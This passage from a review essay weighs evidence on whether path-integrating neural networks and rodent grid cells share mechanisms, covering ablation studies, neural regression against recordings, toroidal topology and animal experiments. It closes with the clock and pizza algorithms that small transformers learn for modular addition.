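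Most of these objectives favour one band of spatial frequencies. With a centre-surround target, the band comes from the target's tuning curve. Dorrell and Whittington show that σ sets the band in the distance-preserving loss, because waves much longer than σ hardly change between the pairs of positions that count, while short waves make the codes for nearby positions too different. In Dorrell and colleagues' objective, the band comes from the size of the visited area and the resolution l. The rescaling in Xu and colleagues' network has a related effect. If a code made of waves has length 1 and preserves distance with scale s, the average squared frequency of its waves, weighted by their power, must be 2s².

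Without the lower limit of the frequency band, grid cells usually don't appear. The distance-preserving loss gives place cells when σ is very large. In Dorrell and colleagues' analysis, a repeating space without the preference for visited areas also favours place cells. A plain Gaussian target, which has no lower limit, usually gave no lattice in the retraining experiments. The agreement among these models is therefore better evidence that a frequency band, non-negative activity and a shared update lead to grids than that path integration alone does.

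A shared ingredient is not necessarily an artifact. Animals explore limited areas and have little use for unlimited precision, so Dorrell and colleagues' band is better justified than the inhibitory surround. If brains face the same limits, networks and brains could converge for the same reason.

The modellers also knew in advance that grid cells fire in hexagonal patterns. They could keep adding or changing conditions until hexagons appeared, and objectives that failed were less likely to be published. Agreement among models selected this way is weak evidence of universality, so predictions about facts the modellers were not trying to reproduce are a better test. Dorrell and colleagues predicted that modules should be rotated relative to one another by 3° to 8°, and a preliminary comparison with rat data was favourable. Their theory also predicts regular lattices in three-dimensional space,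 but recordings from animals moving in three dimensions have not shown them.

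## Removing units and tracing connections

A hexagonal activity map shows where a unit is active, but not how the rest of the network uses that activity. In an artificial network, researchers can test this by silencing any unit or cutting any connection and running the same paths again. Several groups have done this in networks trained to path-integrate and found that the units with the most grid-like maps were not the most important for tracking movement.

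### Silencing grid-like and band-like units

In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) reused the 4,096-unit network design of Sorscher and colleagues. They trained the network in three simulated rooms that differed only in where the target place cells were active.

Schøyen and colleagues first set aside 954 units that were never active and 11 that were unusually active but barely tuned to position. They rotated each remaining unit's activity map a degree at a time, correlated each rotated version with the original, and used a clustering algorithm to group units with similar symmetry. Three of the 18 groups contained band-like units, and the stripes in these groups ran at about 60° to one another. The researchers merged the three groups by hand into a set of 604 units. They call these units toroidal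 because their joint activity lay on a torus. The torus persisted in all three rooms.

For comparison, Schøyen and colleagues took the 604 units with the highest grid scores. Only 56 units were in both sets, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance, or 116 if only active units are counted. Part of this shortfall is due to the definitions, since a striped map doesn't match itself after a 60° rotation and therefore gets a low grid score. The effect of removing each set is more important than the overlap.

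The researchers silenced a unit by setting its incoming recurrent and velocity weights to zero. They removed units from each set ten at a time, in random order, and measured the position error at the end of a path. They repeated this 30 times. Removing high-scoring grid units increased the error about as much as removing random units, while removing toroidal units increased it far more. The torus was still recognisable after they removed 50 toroidal units, but after they removed 200, about 5 per cent of the network, it had collapsed and the network could hardly path-integrate. Removing 200 random units left the torus intact.

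Removing high-scoring grid units was only as harmful as removing random units, but it may still have done harm. A random sample of 200 units contains about 47 silent ones, which can't matter, and about 30 toroidal ones. A sample of 200 high-scoring grid units contains about 19 toroidal ones. Both curves therefore show the effect of removing a mixture of units, and neither isolates the contribution of the grid units. A cleaner test would remove only grid units outside the toroidal set and compare the effect with that of removing equally active units of other kinds. The main contrast still holds, because removing the toroidal units did much more harm than removing either mixture.

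The high-scoring grid units may help read out the network's position rather than update it. A fault in path integration causes error that accumulates along the path, while a fault in the read-out causes a similar error at every step. When Schøyen and colleagues removed 100 grid units, the error stayed almost constant over time, which fits a read-out role. Together, these units did not form a torus or any other simple shape, whereas grid cells in rats do form a torus.

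### An earlier knockout experiment

Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, had already found that grid-like units were dispensable. They used two gated networks, a UGRNN and an LSTM, that had matched recordings from mice especially well. They removed every unit in one layer with a grid score above 0.3, then gradually raised the threshold until they were removing only the most regular units. At each threshold, they compared the damage with that from removing the same number of "heterogeneous" units, whose maps fit no standard cell type.

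Even removing between a fifth and a quarter of the layer reduced performance by at most 1 to 4 per cent. At strict thresholds, the grid-like and heterogeneous units were about equally important. At lenient thresholds, the grid-like units mattered slightly more in the UGRNN and slightly less in the LSTM. Results were similar for units with high border scores, which are most active near walls.

Nayebi and colleagues concluded that the recognisable cell types may be no more important than other units. But their comparison could not have revealed a special role for band-like units. A band-like unit has a low grid score, so it would have counted as heterogeneous, and random sampling would have mixed it with units that do something else. Schøyen and colleagues found a large effect because they grouped units by the shape of their maps before removing them.

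### From stripes to a torus

It may seem odd that band-like units form a torus, since a torus is also the signature of a grid-cell module. The reason is that a set of striped units with different offsets stores an angle. If the stripes repeat every λ centimetres along a direction e, a movement Δx changes the angle by

Δφ = (360°/λ) e·Δx

where e·Δx is the part of the movement that lies along e. Suppose that one set of stripes measures movement to the east, another measures movement 60° north of east, and both repeat every 80 cm. A 20 cm step east advances the first angle by 90° and the second by 45°, because only 10 cm of the step lies along the second direction. A 20 cm step north leaves the first angle unchanged and advances the second by 78°.

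Each angle corresponds to a point on a circle, and a pair of independent angles corresponds to a point on a torus. A third set of stripes, rotated another 60°, adds no independent angle because its angle is always the second minus the first. Three groups of band-like units can therefore share one torus, as they did in Schøyen and colleagues' network.

A grid-like map is easy to make from these angles. A unit that is active only where the first two angles are both zero responds where two sets of stripes cross. In this example, the crossings form a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of 92 cm. A network can therefore do all its path integration with stripes and still contain convincing hexagonal maps, and you couldn't tell from the maps or the torus which units perform the integration.

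### Tracing the pathway from velocity to position

Removing a unit silences everything it does. Cutting only the connections from one group to another is more selective, because both groups stay active and lose only one line of communication. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, used this method to trace how a trained network turns velocity into position. Their analysis had three steps:

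1. They classified the units by their activity maps, as an experimenter would classify neurons, and separated band cells from grid cells.
2. They pruned the connections between groups to find out which routes the information took. If a network fails when velocity can't reach one group but works when velocity can't reach another, the first group is the one that receives the movement signal.
3. They analysed each group's internal dynamics as a possible continuous attractor, to see whether it could hold a bump of activity and shift it.

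The result was a hierarchy in which velocity goes first to the band cells, band and grid cells then perform path integration together, and the grid cells output the location. Dorrell and Whittington explain that the network splits a two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones. In each direction, a population of band cells integrates movement on a ring, as the head-direction circuit does for turns. The grid cells form from the band cells because the target favours a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

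Chu and colleagues then built a circuit by hand on the same plan, with one-dimensional band attractors feeding a sheet of grid cells. They argue that this challenges the usual view that grid cells are the main integrator of velocity. It does challenge that view for trained networks of this type, but for the brain it shows only that another design is possible.

This pathway fits the theory that the hexagons come from the training target, which is the output researchers train the network to produce. If band cells do most of the integrating and grid cells are nearer the output, the hexagons in these networks depend more on that target than on how the network tracks movement.

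### Why a network might use both kinds of unit

Members of the same group later proposed that band cells integrate movement while grid cells represent distances. In *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, Chu, He and colleagues (2026) support each half of this claim with a separate experiment.

To test integration, researchers built three circuits by hand. One had only band cells, one had only grid cells, and one had both. Each circuit had 225, 400, 625 or 900 neurons in total and followed the same noisy velocity signals for 1,200 steps. The band-only circuit was the most accurate. With 225 or 400 neurons, the grid-only circuit made errors roughly ten times as large, and it needed 900 neurons to approach the accuracy that the band-only circuit reached with 225. The grid-only circuit needs more neurons because its sheet has one for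 every combination of two angles, while the band-only circuit stores each angle on a separate ring. Distinguishing 20 values of each angle takes 400 neurons on a sheet but only 40 on two rings.

However, the circuits were extremely small. The researchers divided the neurons among five modules, and each module of the grid-only circuit contained five sheets. With 225 neurons, each sheet measured 3 × 3, which is hardly enough to hold a bump of activity. With 900, each measured only 6 × 6. The researchers also set each circuit's sensitivity to velocity at the 900-neuron size and kept it fixed, which may have put the smaller grid circuits at a further disadvantage. A trained network with 4,096 units has room for five sheets of 28 × 28, and a real module has thousands of cells. Rings do have an advantage when neurons are very scarce, but this experiment does not show that scarcity led larger networks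 to use band cells.

To study distance, the researchers trained a small feedforward network to turn coordinates into the activity of 32 units, so that differences in activity matched distances on the floor. One version used straight-line distance and the other used Manhattan distance, the distance along a grid of streets. Two places separated by 3 m east and 4 m north are 5 m apart in a straight line and 7 m apart by Manhattan distance. Across ten pairs of networks, those trained on straight-line distance had higher grid scores, while those trained on Manhattan distance had higher stripe scores.

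This result agrees with the distance-preserving models of the previous section. The comparison is well designed because the paired networks had the same starting weights and saw the same positions. But fewer than half of the units had maps that could be given a grid score (117 of 320 in the straight-line networks and 153 of 320 in the others). The experiment shows that grid cells suit straight-line distance, but because these networks did not path-integrate, it does not establish whether the grid-like units in a path-integrating network serve that purpose.

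The researchers also tried the idea in vision transformers, which classify images by dividing them into patches. A standard method encodes each patch's horizontal and vertical positions separately, much like two sets of band cells. Their version, modelled on grid cells, uses three directions. It was more accurate on three of five image collections and less accurate on two. They report an improvement on all five, but only by choosing the better of two new versions for each collection. Even a larger gain in image classification would not be evidence about what grid cells do in an animal.

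### How the brain appears to shift its grid

In the standard attractor account of the brain, grid cells perform path integration themselves, through shifted connections like those Burak and Fiete wired by hand. Each pure grid cell excites conjunctive cells that share its lattice, and these project back to pure grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the conjunctive cells' preferred direction. Si, Romani and Tsodyks (2014) built a version with conjunctive cells in *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells*. It still path-integrated well after they randomly disturbed its connections, so the mechanism does not depend on perfect wiring.

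The best evidence that the brain has these shifted connections comes from Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*. They recorded hundreds of cells at once in each of 16 rats and compared the spike times of 1.4 million pairs. If one cell consistently fired between 0.7 and 4.7 milliseconds after another, they treated the pair as probably connected. They found 188 probable connections among the 49,091 pairs that contained one conjunctive cell and one pure grid cell.

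The researchers could measure the offset between the two lattices in 85 of these connected pairs. The pure grid cell's lattice was shifted by an average of 26 per cent of the grid spacing, and the shift tended to point in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. The two directions differed by an average of 0.4°, with a standard deviation of 55°, so individual pairs often deviated considerably. Across the connected pairs, however, the shifts followed the pattern that the attractor account predicts, which did not appear in unconnected pairs.

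Dorrell and Whittington call this a "ringing endorsement" of the attractor model. It is good evidence for the wiring, since modellers had predicted the shift long before anyone measured it. But spike timing is indirect evidence of a connection, and Vollan and colleagues did not silence the conjunctive cells to see whether path integration failed. They were also studying sweeps faster than the rat's own movement, in which the position encoded by the grid cells moves outward from the animal about eight times a second, alternately to the left and right. The circuit they describe would steer these sweeps. The same connections could also shift the grid as the rat walks, but that is a further inference.

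No one has reported a trained network that path-integrates with conjunctive grid cells in this way. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms, and they consider the reason an open question. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because experimenters have also reported band cells in and near the entorhinal cortex, and the measured connections do not rule out a second route through them. Both systems can also be described as continuous attractors in which movement signals shift the activity. They match at that level of description, as weak universality predicts, but the evidence so far suggests that they differ in which cells receive the velocity signal and how those cells are connected.

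### What ablation can miss

A unit can be useful even if the network works without it. Suppose 100 units carry the same signal with independent errors and the network averages them. Removing 20 raises the error by only 12 per cent, although removing all 100 would destroy the signal. Such redundancy could explain why the networks of Nayebi and colleagues lost so little, and it could also reconcile the two studies of band cells. If grid cells deliver the final output, as Chu and colleagues found in 2025, the network would fail if all of them were removed, but removing some may do little harm.

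The number of units removed therefore limits the conclusion. Schøyen and colleagues' curves stop at 360 removed units, but the high-scoring set contains 604. That set was also defined by size, not by a minimum grid score, so it may include mediocre grids and exclude some units that help with the same job. The experiment shows that the network can still path-integrate after losing many grid cells, but that it can lose far fewer toroidal units. Dorrell and Whittington overstate this finding when they summarise it as showing that the network can path-integrate without the grid cells.

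The effects of removing units are also hard to interpret. Two small groups of border-like units in Schøyen and colleagues' network strongly affected the position error when removed. The researchers suggest that these units might correct errors at the walls, help to form place-like outputs, or simply keep the network's activity stable. In the last case, removing them would disrupt path integration even if they carried no information about position. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to disturb what the units encode while preserving their overall level of activity.

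Compensation is a greater problem in animals because a brain can adjust after an ablation, whereas an artificial network's weights stay fixed unless researchers retrain it. Schøyen and colleagues point out that an animal might path-integrate normally after losing its grid cells because other cells had taken over. They recommend measuring performance repeatedly, since a sudden rise in error followed by a recovery would reveal the adjustment. If the brain adjusted too quickly to measure, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the grid cells had never mattered.

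The choice of task can hide a unit's function, so a grid unit that looks unnecessary on a short path in a familiar room might still matter elsewhere. Schøyen and colleagues tested paths of 20 steps, which at their simulated speeds are about 40 cm long, roughly half the spacing of the network's own grids. They also gave the network its starting position. Grid cells are thought to be most useful over long distances and in unfamiliar places, and this test included neither. When the researchers trained the same network design in 10 or 50 rooms instead of three, the spatial patterns faded and the errors stayed higher for longer.

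Chu and colleagues' 2026 paper turns this concern into predictions for animals. Blocking movement signals to band cells should severely impair navigation in the dark, but blocking those to grid cells should not. Disturbing the grid cells themselves should mainly affect tasks that depend on distances, such as taking a shortcut or learning the layout of a new place. The mice with disrupted grid cells and poor path integration seem to contradict these predictions, but they don't settle the matter, because an animal returning home in the dark must both add up its movements and work out the direct way back, and failure at either step would look the same.

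## Comparisons with recordings from animal brains

To measure how closely a trained network's units resemble real neurons, researchers record neurons in animals and test how well the units predict the neurons' firing. Experiments on the network alone cannot establish this resemblance. The method, called neural regression, can include every recorded neuron, even the many whose activity maps fit no standard cell type.

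### Predicting neurons from network units

Researchers divide the arena into small bins and average each neuron's firing rate in each bin. They do the same for the network's units as a simulated animal moves through a similar space. For each neuron, they then look for a weighted sum of units that reproduces its map:

r̂(x) = c + w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + …

Here r̂(x) is the predicted firing rate at position x, and gᵢ(x) is the activity of unit i there. The researchers choose the constant c and the weights wᵢ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which tends to spread the prediction over many units. Lasso regression penalises their absolute values, which leaves only a few units in the sum. A network with many units could fit almost any map exactly, so the researchers score the prediction on bins they left out of the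 fitting.

Nayebi and colleagues applied this method to 620 entorhinal cells from 12 foraging mice. They fitted the weights on a random 20 per cent of the bins and tested the predictions on the other 80 per cent. They first used the cells of some mice to predict those of others, to find out how well a good model should score. Pairing each cell with its best match captured only about half of the variation. Weighted sums, mostly fitted by ridge regression, did much better, with a typical correlation above 0.8 between predicted and actual firing. Cells of no recognisable type were just as predictable as grid cells, so their activity is also consistent across animals.

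The researchers then used networks instead of source mice to predict the recorded cells. The best network, which used gated ReLU units and was trained to reproduce simulated place cells, predicted them almost as well as other mice did. Untrained networks and networks trained to output coordinates did worse. A simple model made up mostly of grid cells fitted the population poorly. Weighted sums of the simulated place cells captured only about half of the explainable variation, so the training target alone does not account for the best network's score.

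This network also did well in settings it had not trained in, reaching 90 per cent of the mouse-to-mouse score when it had trained in a larger arena and 82 per cent for mice running along a virtual track. Adding the track's visual landmarks as an input closed most of the remaining gap.

The test behind these scores is less demanding than it sounds, because it mainly rewards interpolation between nearby positions. Firing fields usually span several bins, and for a held-out bin away from the walls, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of its eight neighbours was in the fitted fifth. The track recordings came from different mice, so the researchers had to fit new weights to match the network's units to those neurons. Only the network itself carried over to the new setting.

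In recordings from rats with and without a reward in the arena, the network predicted the cells well within each condition but failed to predict them across both. The match improved when Nayebi and colleagues made the simulated animal sometimes run straight to the reward.

They also compared the distributions of grid scores, which requires no fitting. For any given score, the share of units scoring below it in the best network was within 4 percentage points of the share of real cells, a difference that chance could explain. For most architectures, though, untrained networks matched the brain's distribution better than trained ones. A network can therefore have a fairly realistic mix of grid scores without having learned to navigate.

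### Why more dimensions can mean a better fit

Schaeffer and colleagues found the high scores puzzling because similar networks in their own sweep developed few grid cells and only one grid spacing. In their 2022 paper, they suggested that the scores depend on how many dimensions a network's activity spans.

If the recorded maps mix 100 unrelated patterns in equal amounts, a network whose units span 20 of them can capture at most 20 per cent of the variation, while one whose units span 80 can capture 80 per cent. These percentages do not depend on how the network produces the patterns or what it uses them for.

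The usual measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio. Researchers find the independent directions in which the units' joint activity varies and the variance λ along each one. These variances are the eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix, and

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4² / 4 = 4. Eigenvalues of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 13² / 103, or about 1.6. In the second case the activity still varies in four directions, but most of the variation lies along one of them.

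Schaeffer and colleagues trained the five architectures that Nayebi and colleagues had used, with five seeds each. Architectures with higher participation ratios, a measure of dimensionality, had higher published scores. The researchers warned that this was not yet strong evidence, and they could not examine the original analysis because its code was not public. Networks with higher dimensionality could also have learned a better solution to the task. Among the networks of Nayebi and colleagues, the more accurate path integrators also tended to predict neurons better. Comparing networks with equal dimensionality but different mechanisms would help to show whether the scores reflect dimensionality itself or the better solution.

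Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that the same relationship would appear in other species and senses. According to their 2023 rejoinder, two independent groups soon found it. Elmoznino and Bonner compared image-recognition networks with the visual cortex of macaques, while Tuckute and colleagues compared audio networks with scans of the human auditory cortex. In all three cases, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the participation ratio, so each doubling of dimensionality raised the score by about the same amount. The rejoinder also cites a test by Han and colleagues in which neural regression did poorly at identifying the correct network from a set of candidates that included it.

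Canatar, Feather and colleagues challenged the simplest version of the objection in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023). In their data, the participation ratio was not well correlated with prediction error. Their theory explains this by showing that the error depends on both the directions in which the activity varies and the amount of variance along each. In many of their comparisons, the directions mattered more. In the example above, spanning 80 patterns does not help a network predict the neurons if the neurons use none of those patterns.

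Schaeffer and colleagues cite the same theory to support their own position, because it allows a network to score well without sharing any mechanism with the brain. The two readings are compatible. The number of dimensions alone does not predict the score, but a network can have the right dimensions for reasons unrelated to how the brain produces them. Two smooth codes for position in the same room are likely to have many patterns in common even if they come from different circuits.

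Running the regression in both directions may limit the advantage of extra dimensions. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), researchers predict each neuron from a model's units and then each unit from the neurons. If the average scores are F and R, the combined score is

2FR / (F + R)

The harmonic mean of scores of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.32, well below their ordinary average of 0.5. A network with many patterns that the brain lacks should score lower when the neurons are used to predict the network, because they cannot predict those patterns. But this score can also be low because experimenters recorded too few neurons. Even high scores in both directions show only that the network and the recorded neurons carry similar patterns.

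Matching the brain's dimensionality alone is also uninformative. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) shows that randomly connected networks match it without any fine-tuning, once the calculation accounts for limits such as finite recording time.

### Testing the theory on real place cells

Researchers can also test a model's assumptions. Sorscher and colleagues assume that the correlation between place-cell activity at two locations depends only on their relative position, so a table of these correlations should be constant along each diagonal. Schaeffer and colleagues computed such tables from 320 recording sessions and measured how far each was from the nearest table with constant diagonals. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from 15,000 simulated place cells of the kind used to train networks. The tables from real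 cells deviated significantly from constant diagonals, and their leading eigenvectors did not repeat across space.

The eigenvectors are the more relevant result because, in the theory, they determine the form of the grid. The significance test shows that real and simulated place cells differ, but not whether the difference is large enough to prevent a lattice. Recording noise would also make a perfectly uniform population look somewhat irregular. A more direct test would be to train networks on the recorded place-cell activity and see whether grids appear.

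The theory also needs an inhibitory surround. This is missing from place cells' firing rates, but it might still appear in their voltage, below the threshold for firing. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of it in voltage recordings from three published studies. The target might instead correspond only to the part of a place cell's input that comes from grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no data set or technique that could test this, so that version of the theory remains untested.

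### Small differences within a module

Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules*, used 420 cells from eight modules to test whether the small differences in grid spacing and orientation between cells in a module are real. They randomly divided each cell's recording into two halves and measured spacing and orientation in both. If the differences between cells were only noise, the two halves of one cell's recording would differ as much as two separate cells do. Instead, the average difference in spacing was 3.6 cm between cells and 1.7 cm between halves of the same cell's recording. For orientation, the differences were 1.9° and 1.4°.

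The comparable variation in path-integrating networks is only modest evidence in their favour. The variation shrank when the researchers increased the penalty on large weights, so it depends on a training setting. Imperfect learning would also make almost any lattice slightly uneven.

Redman and colleagues suggest that this variation may help explain why such networks predict real neurons so well. Their explanation overlaps with the dimensionality objection, because differences in spacing or orientation add dimensions. Apart from a constant, shifted copies of a simple three-wave lattice span only six dimensions, two for each wave (a sine and a cosine).

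The variation may also be useful to the animal. In simulations, a decoder located the animal more accurately from a single module with realistic variation than from one with identical lattices. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that the variation might emerge from a theory that allows some error in path integration.

### A torus predicted before anyone recorded it

Attractor models passed a harder test than the one neural regression provides, since they predicted that grid modules would have toroidal activity before experimenters could record enough cells to check. To look for the torus, Gardner and colleagues represented a module's joint activity at each moment as a point in six-dimensional space. They placed a ball around each point and gradually enlarged the balls until they all overlapped. Holes that persist through much of this process reveal the shape of the data. A torus has one connected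 piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. In all six modules recorded from foraging rats, these features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

A torus in the neural activity of an exploring animal is only weak evidence about wiring, because any set of shifted copies of the same lattice can produce one. The activity maps are not conclusive either. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, simulated networks with different attractor geometries produced maps with similar grid scores and spacings.

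Recordings from sleep provide better evidence, because the animal's surroundings cannot impose the pattern then. Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Where it persisted, the cells largely kept their positions on it. A cell's preferred point moved about 32° on average between foraging and REM sleep, compared with 136° in shuffled data. This stability fits the attractor models, but not models in which grid cells simply inherit their pattern from their inputs.

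Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, found the same toroidal structure in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. The cells kept their places on the torus when the mice moved freely in an arena. In virtual reality, the torus also persisted in darkness. Di Sarra and colleagues found that neural oscillations contribute to the torus's appearance, but that shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on it.

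The persistence of the torus is good evidence for an attractor in the brain. It is weaker evidence that training on path integration produces grid cells, because the models that made the prediction had connections chosen by hand.

### What animals use grid cells for

The biological evidence linking grid cells to path integration comes partly from animals with disrupted grid cells, but these disruptions also affect other cells. The review *Spatial memory deficits in Alzheimer's disease* describes mice that lacked NMDA receptors, which neurons use to receive signals, in and around the entorhinal cortex. Their grids were less regular, but the main neurons in the area also became less selective for place. Mice without one type of AMPA receptor, another signal receptor, had trouble returning home when they had few external cues. The review concludes that intact grid coding is necessary for path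 integration, which goes too far because losing a receptor can impair many kinds of cell at once.

*Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* reports a similar link in mice with a mutation that models early Alzheimer's disease. In complete darkness, 29 per cent of the adult mutant mice reached their refuge on first contact with the wall, compared with 57 per cent of healthy mice of the same age. However, the researchers tested homing in different mice from those whose grid cells they recorded, so they could not check whether the animals with the most disrupted grids made the largest errors.

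Recordings in darkness seem to count against the idea that grid cells perform path integration. Chen, Manson and colleagues (2016), in *Absence of Visual Input Results in the Disruption of Grid Cell Firing*, found that the grid pattern in mice deteriorated without light, even when head-direction signals were largely intact. If grid cells perform path integration, an animal should need them most in the dark.

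A more recent experiment suggests that grid cells can track movement even when their maps look disordered. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) recorded 931 grid cells from 17 mice. Each mouse left its home base, searched a round platform for a lever, pressed it and returned home for food. The researchers moved the lever regularly and ran many trials in darkness. During this task, the cells' average maps lost their hexagonal pattern, but pairs of cells that had fired together during ordinary foraging still did so.

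Peng and colleagues used these stable relationships to decode the module's position on its torus from moment to moment, then reconstructed the mouse's path from the changes in that position. While the mouse searched, the grid was anchored to the room. In 23 of the 24 sessions analysed, the grid shifted and became anchored to the lever when the mouse reached it in darkness. Ordinary maps average over these shifts and over accumulated errors, which blurs the lattice.

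The grid's orientation also drifted in the dark, and the drift predicted the direction the mouse took home. This links grid cells to path integration within single journeys, which averaged maps cannot show. But the evidence is a correlation, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether grid cells do the integrating or receive the result from elsewhere.

The experiment also reveals a weakness in the comparisons between networks and brains. Most trained networks track position in a single frame of reference, and Nayebi and colleagues compared theirs mainly with foraging mice. A network could match grid cells well during foraging without reproducing how these cells re-anchor within seconds during a homing task.

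The reviewers of Dorrell and Whittington's article in *eLife* all thought it overstated the biological evidence. One pointed out that grid cells might perform path integration or merely reflect its output. Another praised Gil and colleagues' 2018 study of mice with disrupted grid cells, but said its results could have other explanations because path integration is hard to isolate in rodents. The same reviewer noted that grid patterns weaken in large and three-dimensional spaces, where animals still path-integrate to some extent.

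Dorrell and Whittington conceded that they had presented the evidence from disrupted grid cells as "stronger than the reality" and promised to moderate their claims. They still believe three lines of evidence point to path integration: the disruption experiments, the theories in which path integration leads to grid cells, and the attractor models that predicted connections later found in the brain. The theories are the least persuasive because their designers already knew which pattern they had to produce. The attractor models have the best record of prediction, but they explain only how a circuit could move the grid, not what the rest of the brain does with it.

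## Small networks trained many times on one task

Comparisons between networks and brains are hard to interpret partly because nobody has a complete list of the ways an animal could path-integrate. In arithmetic, researchers can work out possible methods on paper, train hundreds of small networks, and test each one on every possible input. Even so, researchers who analyzed the same kinds of network have disagreed about which method the networks use and about how similar two methods must be to count as one.

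### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. Many of these studies use p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn how they relate. It gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, called a logit, and its output is the answer with the highest score.

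In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on this task. A transformer converts each number into an embedding, a list of learned values. An attention layer mixes the two embeddings, and further layers turn the mixture into logits. In some of the networks, the embeddings place the numbers around a circle. The number a sits at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. One network can use several circles with different frequencies.

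The clock method adds the two angles. With p = 12 and k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, the position of 3. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs to multiply them:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Attention can provide this multiplication. The logit for an answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Nanda and colleagues had earlier described this method in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113.

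The pizza method averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 5 is at 225°, 0.26 of the circle's radius from the centre. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is at 45°, 0.97 of the radius from the centre. The two midpoints are in opposite directions, so they are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, and every other answer has its own line.

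To find the line, the network has to treat opposite directions as the same. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the angle, so 45° and 225° both become 90°. The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The method's weakness is the first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a 12-hour clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the same, even though their sum is different. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak signals. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

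### How architecture decides between clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. They used two measures to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to the first and second embeddings affect a logit. The pizza method uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the effects should be identical. The score was 99 per cent with fixed attention and 33 per cent with standard attention. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the gap between the two numbers. It was 0.17 with fixed attention, as expected for the pizza method, and 0.85 with standard attention.

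Fixed attention adds the embeddings together before the network does anything nonlinear. This design almost guarantees near-symmetric gradients, which makes the gradient result less informative. Isolating single circles in the fixed-attention network gives better evidence. There, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

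To study networks between these extremes, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M is the learned attention pattern, J is a table of ones, and α is the attention rate. As α rose from 0 to 1, networks of a given width switched from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks switched at a higher α. The researchers attribute this to extra width helping the linear layers more than the attention. Some networks may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

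The architecture does not fully determine which method a network learns. After several tries, training a transformer 1,024 units wide with standard attention also produced the pizza method. In another network with standard attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

The clock and pizza algorithms together describe only a minority of the networks. The main comparison includes only networks whose embeddings scored at least 99.5 per cent on a test of circularity. Among transformers that solved the task, 34 per cent of those with one layer met this threshold, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

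This selection is easy to overlook. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites the same paper to support its claim that two-dimensional circular structure is a "robust empirical regularity" in modular addition. The strict cut-off probably excluded some networks that do use circles, because a network can fail it by mixing two frequencies in one direction of its embeddings. The published figures do not show how many such networks were excluded.

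### A dispute over whether the clock exists

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks are essentially the same. They start from the observation that the input to a typical first-layer unit is close to a sum of two waves, one for each number:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If the two shifts φ and φ′ are equal in every unit of a given frequency, the units' joint activity lies on a flat disc, as the midpoints in the pizza method do. If the shifts are independent, the activity lies on a torus.

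The researchers downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, a clock and a pizza, and examined a group of units in each. Both groups formed a disc, with more than 99 per cent of the variance in two dimensions. They then trained at least 703 networks of their own and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly. In transformers with either kind of attention, the two numbers were usually equal or close together on the circle. Networks without attention that kept the two embeddings separate instead of adding them formed a torus.

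Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They also group the disc and the torus in one family, because the disc is a flattened torus, and say this makes universality plausible again for modular addition.

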